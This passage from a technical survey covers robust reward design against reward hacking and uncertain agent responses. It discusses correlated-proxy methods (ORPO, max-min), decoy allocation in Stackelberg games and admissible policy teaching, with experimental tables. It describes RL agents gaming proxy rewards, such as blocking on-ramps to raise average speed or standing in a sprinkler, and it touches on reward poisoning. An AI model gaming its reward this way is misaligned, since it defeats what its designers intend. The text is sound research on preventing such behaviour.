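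Without incurring a penalty, the adversary can lower an action's reward by at most $\tau\log|A|$, and only by raising the rewards of other actions in the same state above their proxy values. Entropy therefore protects mainly against errors about which action is best in a state. It gives little protection if the proxy overstates the reward of everything in some region.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe the protected rewards as a set instead of penalizing the adversary for changing the reward. The set limits the total change, averaged over the states the policy visits, so changes in states the policy avoids don't count toward the limit. Unlike the plausible sets in earlier sections, this set therefore depends on the policy. It also grows with the policy's entropy, and they find useful robustness only when the weight on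 entropy is fairly large.

An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019), gives another reason to randomise when the goal is unknown. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar otherwise, and an agent without memory searches until it finds the cookie. If it always looks left, it may search forever. The expected number of attempts is lowest, at 1.8, when the agent picks each jar in proportion to the square root of the probability that the cookie is there, which means looking left two thirds of the time and right one third.

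### Correlated proxies

Designers rarely trust uniformly random behaviour, so a more natural penalty measures the distance from a *reference policy* that already behaves acceptably. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use such a policy to define what makes a proxy reasonable. A designer usually has some typical behaviour in mind and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour.

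The main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward penalises total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. But an agent that optimises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so cars on the highway move freely while others wait indefinitely.

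Let $\psi_0$ be the reference policy's occupancy measure, and let $\mathbb{E}_0$ be an average over the state-action pairs it visits. The proxy $\hat R$ is $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_0\Big[\frac{\hat R-\langle\psi_0,\hat R\rangle}{\hat\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-\langle\psi_0,R\rangle}{\sigma}\Big]=r>0,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under $\psi_0$. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The two rewards can differ by any amount in places the reference policy never goes.

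Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues. The newer definition sets a practical threshold, since a designer whose agent falls below it would have done better to use the reference policy. It also excludes absurd proxies such as $-R$, which is negatively correlated with the true reward.

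### Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation

From here on, let $\hat R$ be normalised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let $m=\langle\psi,\hat R\rangle$ be the new policy's proxy return. Measure how far the policy departs from the reference by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\psi(s,a)^2}{\psi_0(s,a)}-1.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true return over the reference policy, in units of $\sigma$, is at least

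$$\frac1r\Big(m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big).$$

Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the part in brackets. In the proxy's original units, the weight on the penalty is $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the weight is smaller when the proxy is more strongly correlated with the true reward. A policy for which the bound is above zero has provably avoided reward hacking, but there may be no such policy.

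Developers who train language models on human preferences already use a similar penalty, but they usually compare the probabilities of actions in each state instead of the occupancy measures, and they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of chi-squared.

Comparing policies by their actions can miss a large change in outcomes. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a bound like theirs. The difference between comparing actions and comparing outcomes disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because its actions don't affect later states, but it matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

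The choice of divergence matters because the KL penalty for visiting an unusual state-action pair grows only with the logarithm of the occupancy ratio $\psi/\psi_0$, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. If a pair becomes 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm of the ratio is only about 7.

They tested the penalties in five environments: traffic control, glucose control, a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, and a language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table shows median true returns over five runs.

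| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| None (reference policy) | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| True reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 | – | 8.5 |

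Without a penalty, the agent hacked the reward in all five environments. Policies trained with the occupancy penalty beat the reference policy in every environment, and in glucose control they recovered most of the benefit of training on the true reward. But the researchers used the true return to pick the best penalty weight for each method, which a designer with only a proxy cannot do.

### The worst correlated reward

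ORPO starts from a penalty and proves a bound. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the plausible set and compute the worst case exactly. Their set contains every reward with correlation $r$ to the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. Changing the mean or the standard deviation shifts or rescales every policy's worst-case return equally, so they can be 0 and 1:

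$$\mathbb{E}_0[R]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_0[R^2]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_0[R\hat R]=r.$$

The constraints are averages over the reference policy's behaviour, but the return is an average over the new policy's. The first step is to put both on the same footing with the occupancy ratio $L=\psi/\psi_0$:

$$\langle\psi,R\rangle=\mathbb{E}_0[LR],\qquad \mathbb{E}_0[L]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_0[L\hat R]=m,\qquad \mathbb{E}_0[L^2]=1+\chi^2.$$

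The second step attaches a multiplier to each constraint. The adversary minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_0\big[LR-\lambda_1R\hat R-\lambda_2R-\lambda_3R^2\big]+\lambda_1r+\lambda_3.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $R(s,a)$ to zero gives

$$R^*=\frac{L-\lambda_1\hat R-\lambda_2}{2\lambda_3},\qquad \lambda_3<0.$$

The third step uses the constraints to find the multipliers. A mean of zero requires $\lambda_2=1$, and the correlation constraint requires $\lambda_1=m-2r\lambda_3$. The variance constraint then gives $2\lambda_3=-\sqrt{(\chi^2-m^2)/(1-r^2)}$, so

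$$R^*=r\hat R-\sqrt{1-r^2}\ \frac{L-1-m\hat R}{\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}}.$$

The first term follows the proxy. The second lowers the reward for whatever the policy does more often than the reference policy, except where a high proxy reward accounts for the increase. Averaging $LR^*$ gives the worst-case return:

$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

The reference policy's return is 0 under every reward in the set, so this is also the guaranteed gain over the reference policy. The square root is always defined because $m^2\le\chi^2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

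Setting the derivative to zero finds the true minimum here, even though the set is not convex. Once the mean and the correlation are fixed, the remaining choices form a sphere, and a linear function on a sphere has only one minimum, directly opposite its maximum.

Suppose the reference policy chooses each of three actions with probability 1/3, and the normalised proxy rewards are 1, 0.37 and −1.37. Always taking the first action gives $m=1$ and $\chi^2=2$. At $r=0.6$ the guaranteed gain is $0.6-0.8=-0.2$, and the worst reward is $(-0.20,\ 1.31,\ -1.11)$, which makes the second action the best. At $r=0.9$ the guaranteed gain is $0.9-0.44$, or about 0.46.

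The max-min policy does better in both cases. It takes the first action with probability 0.58 and the second with probability 0.42, and never takes the third. It changes the reference policy's probabilities in proportion to the proxy reward, so $\chi^2=m^2$ and the second term of the guarantee is zero. The guaranteed gain is 0.44 at $r=0.6$ and 0.66 at $r=0.9$.

A poisoned reward can also satisfy the correlation assumption. In the earlier seven-action example, the poisoned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.63 under a uniformly random reference policy. The max-min policy for that correlation earns a true return of 6.35, compared with 3 for trusting the poisoned reward, 5.43 for choosing at random, and 7.33 for reversing the attack. With this defence, the defender doesn't need to model how the attacker chose the changes, but must know that the poisoned reward still correlates with the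 true one.

### How the objective differs from ORPO's

Liu and colleagues describe ORPO's worst-case guarantee as weak. For the policy that always takes the first of the three actions, ORPO's bound is −0.22 at $r=0.6$ and 0.43 at $r=0.9$, slightly below the exact values. But ORPO's bound and the exact one always have the same sign, because each is positive exactly when $m>\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The same policies therefore provably avoid reward hacking under both bounds. The bounds differ only in how much gain they guarantee, and so in which policy is best under each.

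Relative to the proxy return, max-min weights its penalty by $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, whereas ORPO uses $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The weights are close for a good proxy (0.48 and 0.44 at $r=0.9$) but far apart for a poor one (3.18 and 0.95 at $r=0.3$). Max-min also subtracts $m^2$ from the divergence, so it doesn't penalise a departure from the reference policy that the proxy fully explains. With the three actions, ORPO takes the first action with probability 0.60 at $r=0.6$ and 0.71 at $r=0.9$, while max-min takes it with probability 0.58 at both values of $r$.

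### Rewards built from known features

The correlated set includes many strange rewards, and guarding against all of them can make a policy too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version, linear max-min, for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights, $R=\theta^\top\phi$. In traffic, the features might be speed, acceleration and the gap between cars.

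The adversary now chooses only the weights. The worst weights have no general formula because the features may be correlated with each other. The method therefore first whitens the features, which means applying a linear transformation that makes them uncorrelated and equal in size. Each worst-case weight then has a simple formula, and a numerical solver finds the three multipliers. Whitening is possible only if the reference policy's behaviour is varied enough to tell the features apart. It also mixes the features, so requiring the transformed weights to be non-negative is not quite the same as requiring the original weights to be non-negative.

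A designer can use the worst-case weights to find weaknesses in the proxy. In the traffic task, most of the weight fell on the gap between cars, which suggests that the proxy is easiest to exploit there.

The extra assumption helps when it holds. When the adversary chose the worst weights on the proxy's own features, linear max-min scored 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator, while ordinary max-min scored −0.06 and −1.11. When the adversary could instead use the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacks, linear max-min fell to −0.12 and −0.17, while ordinary max-min's scores didn't change.

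### Estimating the occupancy ratio

Both objectives depend on the ratio $L$, which nobody can compute directly in a large environment. The usual solution is to train a second neural network, called a discriminator, to tell whether a state-action pair came from the new policy or the reference policy. If it is trained perfectly, its output is $\log L$.

Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original code barely trains the discriminator. In the traffic environment, its loss stayed near 1.4, the same as always answering fifty-fifty. Training it much longer took more computing time but brought the loss below 0.2. To separate the effect of this change from that of the new objective, they also ran ORPO with the longer discriminator training.

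### Experiments with the max-min objective

They used the same five environments and trained only on the proxy. The table gives the true returns.

| Environment | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, longer training | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
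| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

Max-min beat the reference policy in every environment. It did better than the original ORPO in two environments and worse in three. When the discriminators were equally well trained, max-min did better in traffic and the tomato gridworld and about as well in the other two. In RLHF, it also beat the 16.12 reached by a common alternative that averages the scores of five reward models.

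The headline result is a different measure, the worst-case return over the correlated set, and here the gaps look enormous.

| Environment (assumed $r$) | ORPO | ORPO, longer training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (0.3) | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic (0.7) | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose (0.9) | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes (0.4) | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| RLHF (0.4) | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

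Max-min training maximises this score, which gives it a built-in advantage. More importantly, the reference policy scores 0 and every trained policy in the table scores lower, so none is guaranteed to beat the reference policy, though most did. In traffic, glucose control and the pandemic simulator, training started from the reference policy's network, so a perfect optimiser could not have finished below 0. The scores in the millions probably reflect a few state-action pairs with huge estimated ratios.

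A better test used rewards that the methods had not optimised against. For traffic and the pandemic simulator, the researchers sampled 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlation levels and averaged each policy's return. Max-min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. Linear max-min was best at some levels, and the reference policy was worst at every level. In a smaller test on the tomato gridworld, with 20 altered rewards, max-min again had the highest average.

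### Choosing the correlation

A designer who can't observe the true reward doesn't know $r$. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and mostly chose the one with the best worst-case score. This method doesn't require the true reward. In the tomato gridworld, $r = 0.2$ scored better than the 0.4 they used, but its policy spent over 200 times as long in situations the reference policy had never visited. Comparing scores across values of $r$ is also questionable, because each value defines a different set of rewards.

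The true return depends heavily on which of the nine values is chosen. This table shows the range of true returns and how many of the values beat the reference policy.

| Environment | Reference | Max-min range | Values that beat it | ORPO range | Values that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −1,428 to −733 | 2 | −1,109 to −670 | 7 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −19.3 to −11.0 | 3 | −12.5 to −11.5 | 2 |
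| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −169 to −33 | 3 | −94 to −51 | 6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 0.13 to 8.24 | 5 | 0.11 to 0.84 | 0 |

ORPO was less sensitive in the first three environments, partly because its formula turns the nine values into a narrow range of penalty weights. In the tomato gridworld, that range contained no good setting, so ORPO needed a wider search.

The failures of max-min at low correlations are surprising because a smaller $r$ means a heavier penalty, which should keep the policy close to the reference. Yet in glucose control and the pandemic simulator, every value up to 0.6 led to a worse policy than the reference. In the three-action example, the exact max-min policy is the same for every $r$ up to about 0.97, so much of the sensitivity to $r$ may come from estimating the ratio and training the policy rather than from the objective itself. The glucose and pandemic results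 also count against the researchers' advice, based on traffic and the tomato gridworld, to start with a moderate value such as 0.3 or 0.4.

Measuring the correlation would be better. If somebody can judge the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, a standard formula gives a confidence interval for $r$. With 50 independent judgements and a sample correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval is 0.67 to 0.88. For a policy with $m=1$ and $\chi^2=2$, the guaranteed gain would be between −0.07 and 0.41, so 50 judgements would not be enough to tell whether the policy is safe to use. Liu and colleagues also propose minimising the largest regret over all values of $r$, but have not tested it.

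### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

The correlation does not constrain the rewards of state-action pairs with $\psi_0=0$. The adversary can make these rewards arbitrarily low, so a policy that spends any time there has no guarantee. To keep the guarantee, an agent has to avoid anything unfamiliar, good or bad, much as an agent using inverse reward design avoids unfamiliar lava.

The worst-case scores above leave out these pairs, and the researchers report separately the share of time each policy spends in them. In traffic, this was 0.04% for ORPO, half that for ORPO with longer discriminator training, and zero for max-min. In the pandemic simulator and glucose control, the discriminator found no such pairs for any policy, but the researchers say it may have missed them.

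In the tomato gridworld, ORPO with longer training scored better than max-min, but max-min spent less time in unfamiliar pairs (0.001% against 0.003%). Liu and colleagues take the latter as evidence that max-min is more robust. But for max-min to perform better overall, the reward in those pairs would have to be more than 13,000 standard deviations below average, which is hard to imagine when the true reward counts watered tomatoes.

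Behaviour that the reference policy shows only occasionally is also a problem. Suppose a good outcome happens 0.1% of the time under the reference policy, and a new policy achieves it half the time. The chi-squared divergence is then at least 249. At $r=0.9$, neither bound guarantees any gain unless the new policy's average proxy reward is at least 6.9 standard deviations above the reference policy's. These methods are therefore best at improving a reference policy that already achieves good outcomes fairly often.

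## Designing a reward for an agent whose response is uncertain

The Chebyshev-centre method outputs a reward and assumes the agent will respond to it perfectly, but in reward design the agent's response is often uncertain.

Researchers often treat this problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a *leader* moves first and a *follower* responds after seeing the move. In computer security, for instance, a network defender (the leader) can plant decoys that look valuable to an intruder (the follower). The defender designs the reward that the intruder expects to gain from each decoy.

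Wu, Ma and colleagues study this setting in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*. The follower has its own reward $R_F$. The leader can add a reward $x(s)\ge 0$ in each state $s$ of a set $D$ (the decoys), up to a total budget $C$. The vector $x$ is an *allocation*. The leader's payoff is the time that the follower spends in $D$, so the standard problem is

$$\max_{x,\,\psi}\ \sum_{s\in D,\,a}\psi(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \psi\in\arg\max_{\psi'}\langle\psi',R_F+x\rangle,\quad x\ge 0,\quad \sum_{s\in D}x(s)\le C.$$

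The maximisation is over both $x$ and the follower's behaviour $\psi$, so the formula assumes that a follower with several equally good responses picks the one the leader likes best.

### Why the standard solution is fragile

In an example from the paper, a follower crosses a small grid and has time for only one of two paths. Path 1 passes a decoy worth $x$ and ends at a goal worth 2, so the follower's total reward is $2+x$. Path 2 ends at a goal worth 3 and passes no decoy. The leader gets 1 if the follower passes the decoy and 0 otherwise.

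| Added reward $x$ | Path 1 pays | Path 2 pays | Leader's payoff if ties go well | Leader's payoff if ties go badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of 1, the standard solution is $x=1$, with a predicted payoff of 1. But the follower is then indifferent between the paths, and if it takes path 2, the leader gets nothing. The leader also gets nothing if the follower thinks the decoy is worth 0.99. With a budget of 1.5, the leader can avoid the problem by adding 1.5, but the standard formula assigns the same predicted payoff to every allocation from 1 to 1.5, so a solver may return any of them.

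If the leader also wants to save money, the best allocation is always at the tie, where the follower is indifferent between responses, because any reward beyond that point is wasted. A similar tie arises when a leader commits to a randomised strategy, such as a patrol schedule. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) studies finite leader-follower games with randomly drawn payoffs. With probability one, the optimal commitment is unique and is either a single action with no harmful tie or a randomised strategy with one. In a harmful tie, the follower has another response that is just as good for itself but worse for the leader.

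The leader could instead assume that the agent will break ties in the way that is worst for the leader, but then there may be no best plan. Suppose that, in the grid, each unit of added reward reduces the leader's payoff by 0.1. Any added reward $x$ above 1 gives the leader $1-0.1x$, so the leader always gains by moving $x$ closer to 1. But at exactly 1, where the agent is indifferent, the leader's worst-case payoff falls below zero. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that such pessimistic problems need stronger conditions to have a solution, and that finding the worst tie-break effectively adds a third level of optimisation.

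Assuming that followers break ties in the leader's favor is even harder to justify when there are several of them. The equilibrium that is best for the leader may be inefficient for the followers, as *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out, so they have little reason to choose it.

### Interior-point allocations and their margin

Wu and colleagues look for an allocation that achieves the standard payoff but stays away from ties. For a given behaviour $\psi$, the *allocation region* is the set of all allocations under which $\psi$ is a best response:

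$$\mathcal P_\psi=\{x:\ \langle\psi,R_F+x\rangle\ge\langle\psi',R_F+x\rangle\ \text{ for all }\psi'\}.$$

The region is convex, with flat faces. An allocation is an *interior-point allocation* if it lies strictly inside a region, and its *margin* is the largest $c$ such that changes totalling up to $c$ across all decoys never move it out of the region. In the grid, the region for path 1 is $x\ge 1$, so an allocation of 1.5 has a margin of 0.5, and an allocation of 1 has no margin because it is on the boundary. An interior-point allocation is *optimal* if it lies inside the region of a behaviour that gives the leader the highest payoff in the standard problem.

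Such an allocation gives the leader the full payoff however the follower breaks ties. Suppose the follower had another best response that gave the leader less. Lowering the added reward in every decoy by a tiny amount $\eta$ would reduce each policy's return to the follower by $\eta$ times the time it spends in decoys, which is $\eta$ times the leader's payoff. The response that is worse for the leader would lose less, so the follower would strictly prefer it. But inside the region, the leader's preferred behaviour remains optimal after any small change, so no such response can exist.

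The same payoff is guaranteed if the follower misperceives the decoys, as long as the errors in its perceived rewards add up to less than the margin. With $x=1.5$, the follower would still take path 1 even if it valued the decoy at 1.01.

The follower may also plan imperfectly. Let $b$ be the gap in the follower's return between its best policy and the best deterministic policy that isn't optimal. If the follower can choose any behaviour within $\delta$ of its best return, the leader gets at least

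$$\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{b}\Big)v^*,$$

where $v^*$ is the optimal payoff. The proof treats the follower's behaviour as a random mixture of deterministic policies. Every unit of probability on a suboptimal policy costs the follower at least $b$, so these policies have a total probability of at most $\delta/b$, and the rest give the leader the full payoff. In the grid with $x=1.5$, the gap is 0.5. A follower willing to lose 0.1 can take path 2 with a probability of at most 0.2, so the leader gets at least 0.8.

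A similar bound holds for a follower that maximises its return plus $\tau$ times the entropy of its choices, a common model of bounded rationality. With returns scaled as before, the leader gets at least $(1-2\tau\log|A|/b)\,v^*$. Suppose the follower chooses between the two paths once, with $\tau=0.1$. At $x=1.5$, it takes path 1 with probability 0.993, although the bound guarantees only 0.72. At $x=1$, the probability is one half no matter how small $\tau$ is.

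### When a robust allocation exists

An optimal interior-point allocation exists exactly when the leader can reach the optimal payoff without spending the whole budget. If some budget is left, the leader can spread part of it evenly over the decoys. This adds a small multiple of the leader's own payoff to the follower's return and so breaks ties in the leader's favour. Wu and colleagues also prove, conversely, that if any optimal allocation is safe against ties, then an optimal interior-point allocation exists. In the grid with a budget of 1, the leader therefore has no safe way to earn a payoff of 1.

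A common informal remedy for ties in Stackelberg games is to perturb the leader's optimal strategy slightly until the follower's best response is unique. This can fail in reward design. Moving in the wrong direction, to $x=0.9$, makes the bad response the unique one, and with a budget of 1, the leader can't move in the right direction. Sometimes no perturbation gives a unique response. If the paper's grid had one fewer obstacle, a second route would lead through the same decoy to the same goal as path 1, so the two routes would tie under every allocation. Uniqueness is the wrong thing to aim for, because this tie is harmless: the leader gets 1 either way.

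A solver may also return a behaviour whose region has no interior. Suppose path 2 also has a decoy, with added reward $x_2$, and the follower has a move that leads to either path with equal probability. This move is optimal only if $2+x_1=3+x_2$, which is a line in the plane of allocations. Choosing path 1 directly is optimal in the whole area where $x_1\ge x_2+1$, so the leader should look for a margin there. Wu and colleagues prove that searching the regions of deterministic policies is enough, although some of these have no interior either.

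This example also shows that the margin can understate robustness. Under the allocation $(1,0)$, the follower is indifferent between the paths, so the margin is zero. But both paths pass a decoy, so the leader gets 1 whichever path the follower takes.

### Finding the widest margin

The method first solves the standard problem to find $v^*$, then searches for the optimal allocation with the widest margin. A change totalling $c$ can be spread over the decoys in infinitely many ways, but because the region is convex, it is enough to check the cases in which the whole change falls on a single decoy. With $K$ decoys $s_1,\dots,s_K$, there are $2K$ such cases, one increase and one decrease for each decoy.

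In every case, the same behaviour $\psi$ must be optimal. Linear programming duality expresses this with a separate set of state values $v_i^{\pm}$ for each case:

$$v_i^{\pm}(s)\ \ge\ R_F(s,a)+x(s)\pm c\,\mathbb 1[s=s_i]+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v_i^{\pm}(s'),$$

with equality for every action that $\psi$ takes. The program maximises $c$ subject to these conditions, the budget, the Bellman flow constraints and the requirement that the leader's payoff is $v^*$. For each state-action pair, either the follower never uses it or the inequality is an equality. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 picks between the two, which makes this a mixed-integer linear program. If the largest $c$ is positive, the allocation is an interior point with that margin.

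### Experiments with decoys

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two grids and a model of an attack on a computer network. In each case the attacker's actions had random effects, each real target was worth 1 to the attacker, and the defender had a budget of 4. The table compares the defender's payoff under the standard allocation and the widest-margin one. The middle columns give the defender's worst payoff if the attacker gives up at most 0.001 of its return. The last two columns give the defender's payoff against an attacker with $\tau=0.01$.

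| Environment | Optimal payoff | Near-ties: standard | Near-ties: widest margin | $\tau=0.01$: standard | $\tau=0.01$: widest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 grid | 0.433 | 0.107 | 0.379 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| 10×10 grid | 0.495 | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.247 | 0.654 | 0.446 | 0.655 |

The standard solution did badly in two environments and well in the 10×10 grid, where it happened to be nearly safe. In the 6×6 grid, its worst payoff was only 0.398 even when the attacker gave up at most one ten-millionth of its return. The extra robustness carried no penalty in these tests because unspent budget has no value in the model. The widest-margin allocations used almost all of the budget every time, while the standard ones used 3.72, 2.90 and 1.22. A defender who has to pay for the decoys' apparent value might not want to spend over three times as much on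 the attack graph.

The margins varied widely. On the attack graph the margin was 1.33, a third of the total added reward. In the 6×6 grid it was 0.087, so the guarantee fails if the attacker's errors about the two decoys add up to more than about 2% of their combined value. Neither method works well against a very irrational attacker in the grids. At $\tau=0.1$ in the 10×10 grid, the widest-margin allocation earned the defender 0.001, whereas a defender who knew $\tau$ could have earned 0.194.

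The guarantees also require the leader to care only about time spent in the states where it can add rewards. Suppose the leader can pay the follower for reaching a destination but wants it to pass through a particular square on the way. If two equivalent routes lead to the destination, any positive payment is an interior point, but the follower is indifferent between the routes and the leader may get nothing. When the leader also cares about other states, Wu and colleagues use a stricter condition, under which the follower's behaviour must stay optimal after small changes to any of its rewards. This also protects against errors about the follower's original reward. However, the condition requires a unique best response, so it cannot be satisfied in this example. It is not yet known in general when it can be.

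### Giving up some payoff for robustness

The widest-margin method requires the full optimal payoff, even if the margin is tiny. A leader might accept a slightly lower payoff for a much wider margin. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, instead fix a limit $\delta$ on the follower's mistakes and maximise the leader's worst payoff over every response within $\delta$ of the follower's best. They study finite games in which the leader commits to a randomised strategy.

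How much the leader loses by protecting itself this way depends on the *inducibility gap* $\Delta$, the largest lead it can give to whichever response it wants to induce. If $\delta<\Delta$ and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most $\delta/\Delta$ compared with the optimistic solution. It can achieve this by mixing the optimistic strategy with the one that most strongly favours the desired response, giving the latter a weight of $\delta/\Delta$, which puts the desired response ahead by at least $\delta$. For example, with $\Delta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the leader loses at most 0.1.

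Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, find a bound without an inducibility gap for contracts, in which a principal sees only outcomes and pays an agent according to them. Let $r$ be the principal's reward for each outcome and $p$ the payments in the best ordinary contract, which earns the principal $\mathrm{OPT}$. Moving the payments towards the rewards makes the contract robust:

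$$p'=p+\sqrt\delta\,(r-p).$$

The agent now gets a share $\sqrt\delta$ of what used to be the principal's profit. An action that lowers this profit by more than $\sqrt\delta$ therefore leaves the agent more than $\delta$ below its best option, so the agent avoids it. The remaining actions yield a profit of at least $\mathrm{OPT}-\sqrt\delta$, of which the principal keeps a share $1-\sqrt\delta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the principal earns at least $\mathrm{OPT}-2\sqrt\delta+\delta$. For $\delta=0.01$, the loss is at most 0.19. Spreading leftover budget evenly over decoys also works by giving the follower a small stake in the leader's success.

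A *linear contract* pays the agent a fixed share of the reward. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes Carroll's result that linear contracts are max-min optimal when the principal knows only some of the actions available to the agent. They aren't generally optimal when the principal knows all the actions and worries only about small mistakes.

### Steering an agent away from forbidden actions

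Sometimes the designer mainly wants to rule certain actions out. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, look for the smallest change to a reward that makes an agent avoid forbidden actions and still do well under the original reward. A policy is *admissible* if it takes no forbidden action in any state it visits. The agent may adopt any deterministic policy whose return under the new reward $R'$ is less than $\epsilon$ below the best. Writing $\mathrm{OPT}_\epsilon(R')$ for the set of these policies, the problem is

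$$\min_{R'}\ \max_{\pi\in\mathrm{OPT}_\epsilon(R')}\ \|R-R'\|_2-\lambda\,\langle\psi^\pi,R\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{every }\pi\in\mathrm{OPT}_\epsilon(R')\text{ is admissible}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the original return matters compared with the size of the change. This problem resembles reward poisoning, but with a set of acceptable policies in place of one target. The designer fixes the margin $\epsilon$ and minimises the change, whereas the decoy problem fixes the budget and maximises the margin. The margin also protects against misperception. If the agent's error about $R'$ is less than $\epsilon/2$ at every state-action pair, the policy that looks best to the agent is still admissible.

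When actions don't affect the next state, there is a simple solution. Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of time spent in state $s$, and $a^*$ the admissible action with the highest original reward there. The designer finds the threshold $z_s$ that solves

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\max\{0,\,R(s,a)-z_s\}=z_s-R(s,a^*)+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu(s)},$$

lowers every other action above the threshold to $z_s$, and sets the reward of $a^*$ to $z_s+\epsilon/\mu(s)$. The total amount taken from the other actions equals the amount added to $a^*$. The division by $\mu(s)$ is necessary because an action in a rarely visited state has little effect on the return, so it needs a bigger lead in reward to create the same margin.

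In the seven-action example, suppose that $\epsilon=1$ and that $a_1$, which has a reward of 10, is forbidden. The best admissible action is $a_7$, with a reward of 9. The equation becomes $10-z=z-8$, so the threshold is $z=9$. The designer lowers $a_1$ to 9 and raises $a_7$ to 10, a change of size 1.41. If $a_7$ is also forbidden, the best remaining action is $a_3$, with a reward of 6. The threshold is then 8, and the designer lowers $a_1$ and $a_7$ to 8 and raises $a_3$ to 9, a change of size 3.74.

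In this special case, the admissible policy with the best original return is also the cheapest to enforce. Once actions affect the next state, the two can differ, and there may be exponentially many admissible policies to consider. Banihashem and colleagues therefore switch to a surrogate problem. The designer picks one admissible policy and makes it beat every policy that behaves differently in the states it visits. Any solution is also valid for the original problem, but it may cost more, because it separates the chosen policy even from other admissible ones. The extra cost is at most

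$$\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive share of time that any deterministic policy spends in a state. With 20 states, four actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\mu_{\min}=0.05$, this is about 18, so the bound is reassuring only when the margin is very small.

The surrogate is still hard to solve exactly, so the researchers use a local search called Constrain&Optimize:

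1. Start with the admissible policy that has the best original return, and estimate the cost of enforcing it.
2. Go through the states this policy visits, starting with those where its action is furthest behind the best one in long-run value, since these are probably expensive to enforce.
3. In each state, ban the policy's current action, find the best admissible policy that remains, and estimate its cost.
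4. If the new policy improves the objective, adopt it, keep the ban and return to step 2. Otherwise, lift the ban and try the next state. Stop when no state gives an improvement.

The search can never end with a worse objective value than that of its starting policy. The tests used $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The table gives the size of the reward change minus the original return, so lower is better. The greedy baseline enforces a policy chosen only to keep the value of its actions close to that of the best ones.

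| Environment | Best admissible policy | Greedy low-cost policy | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
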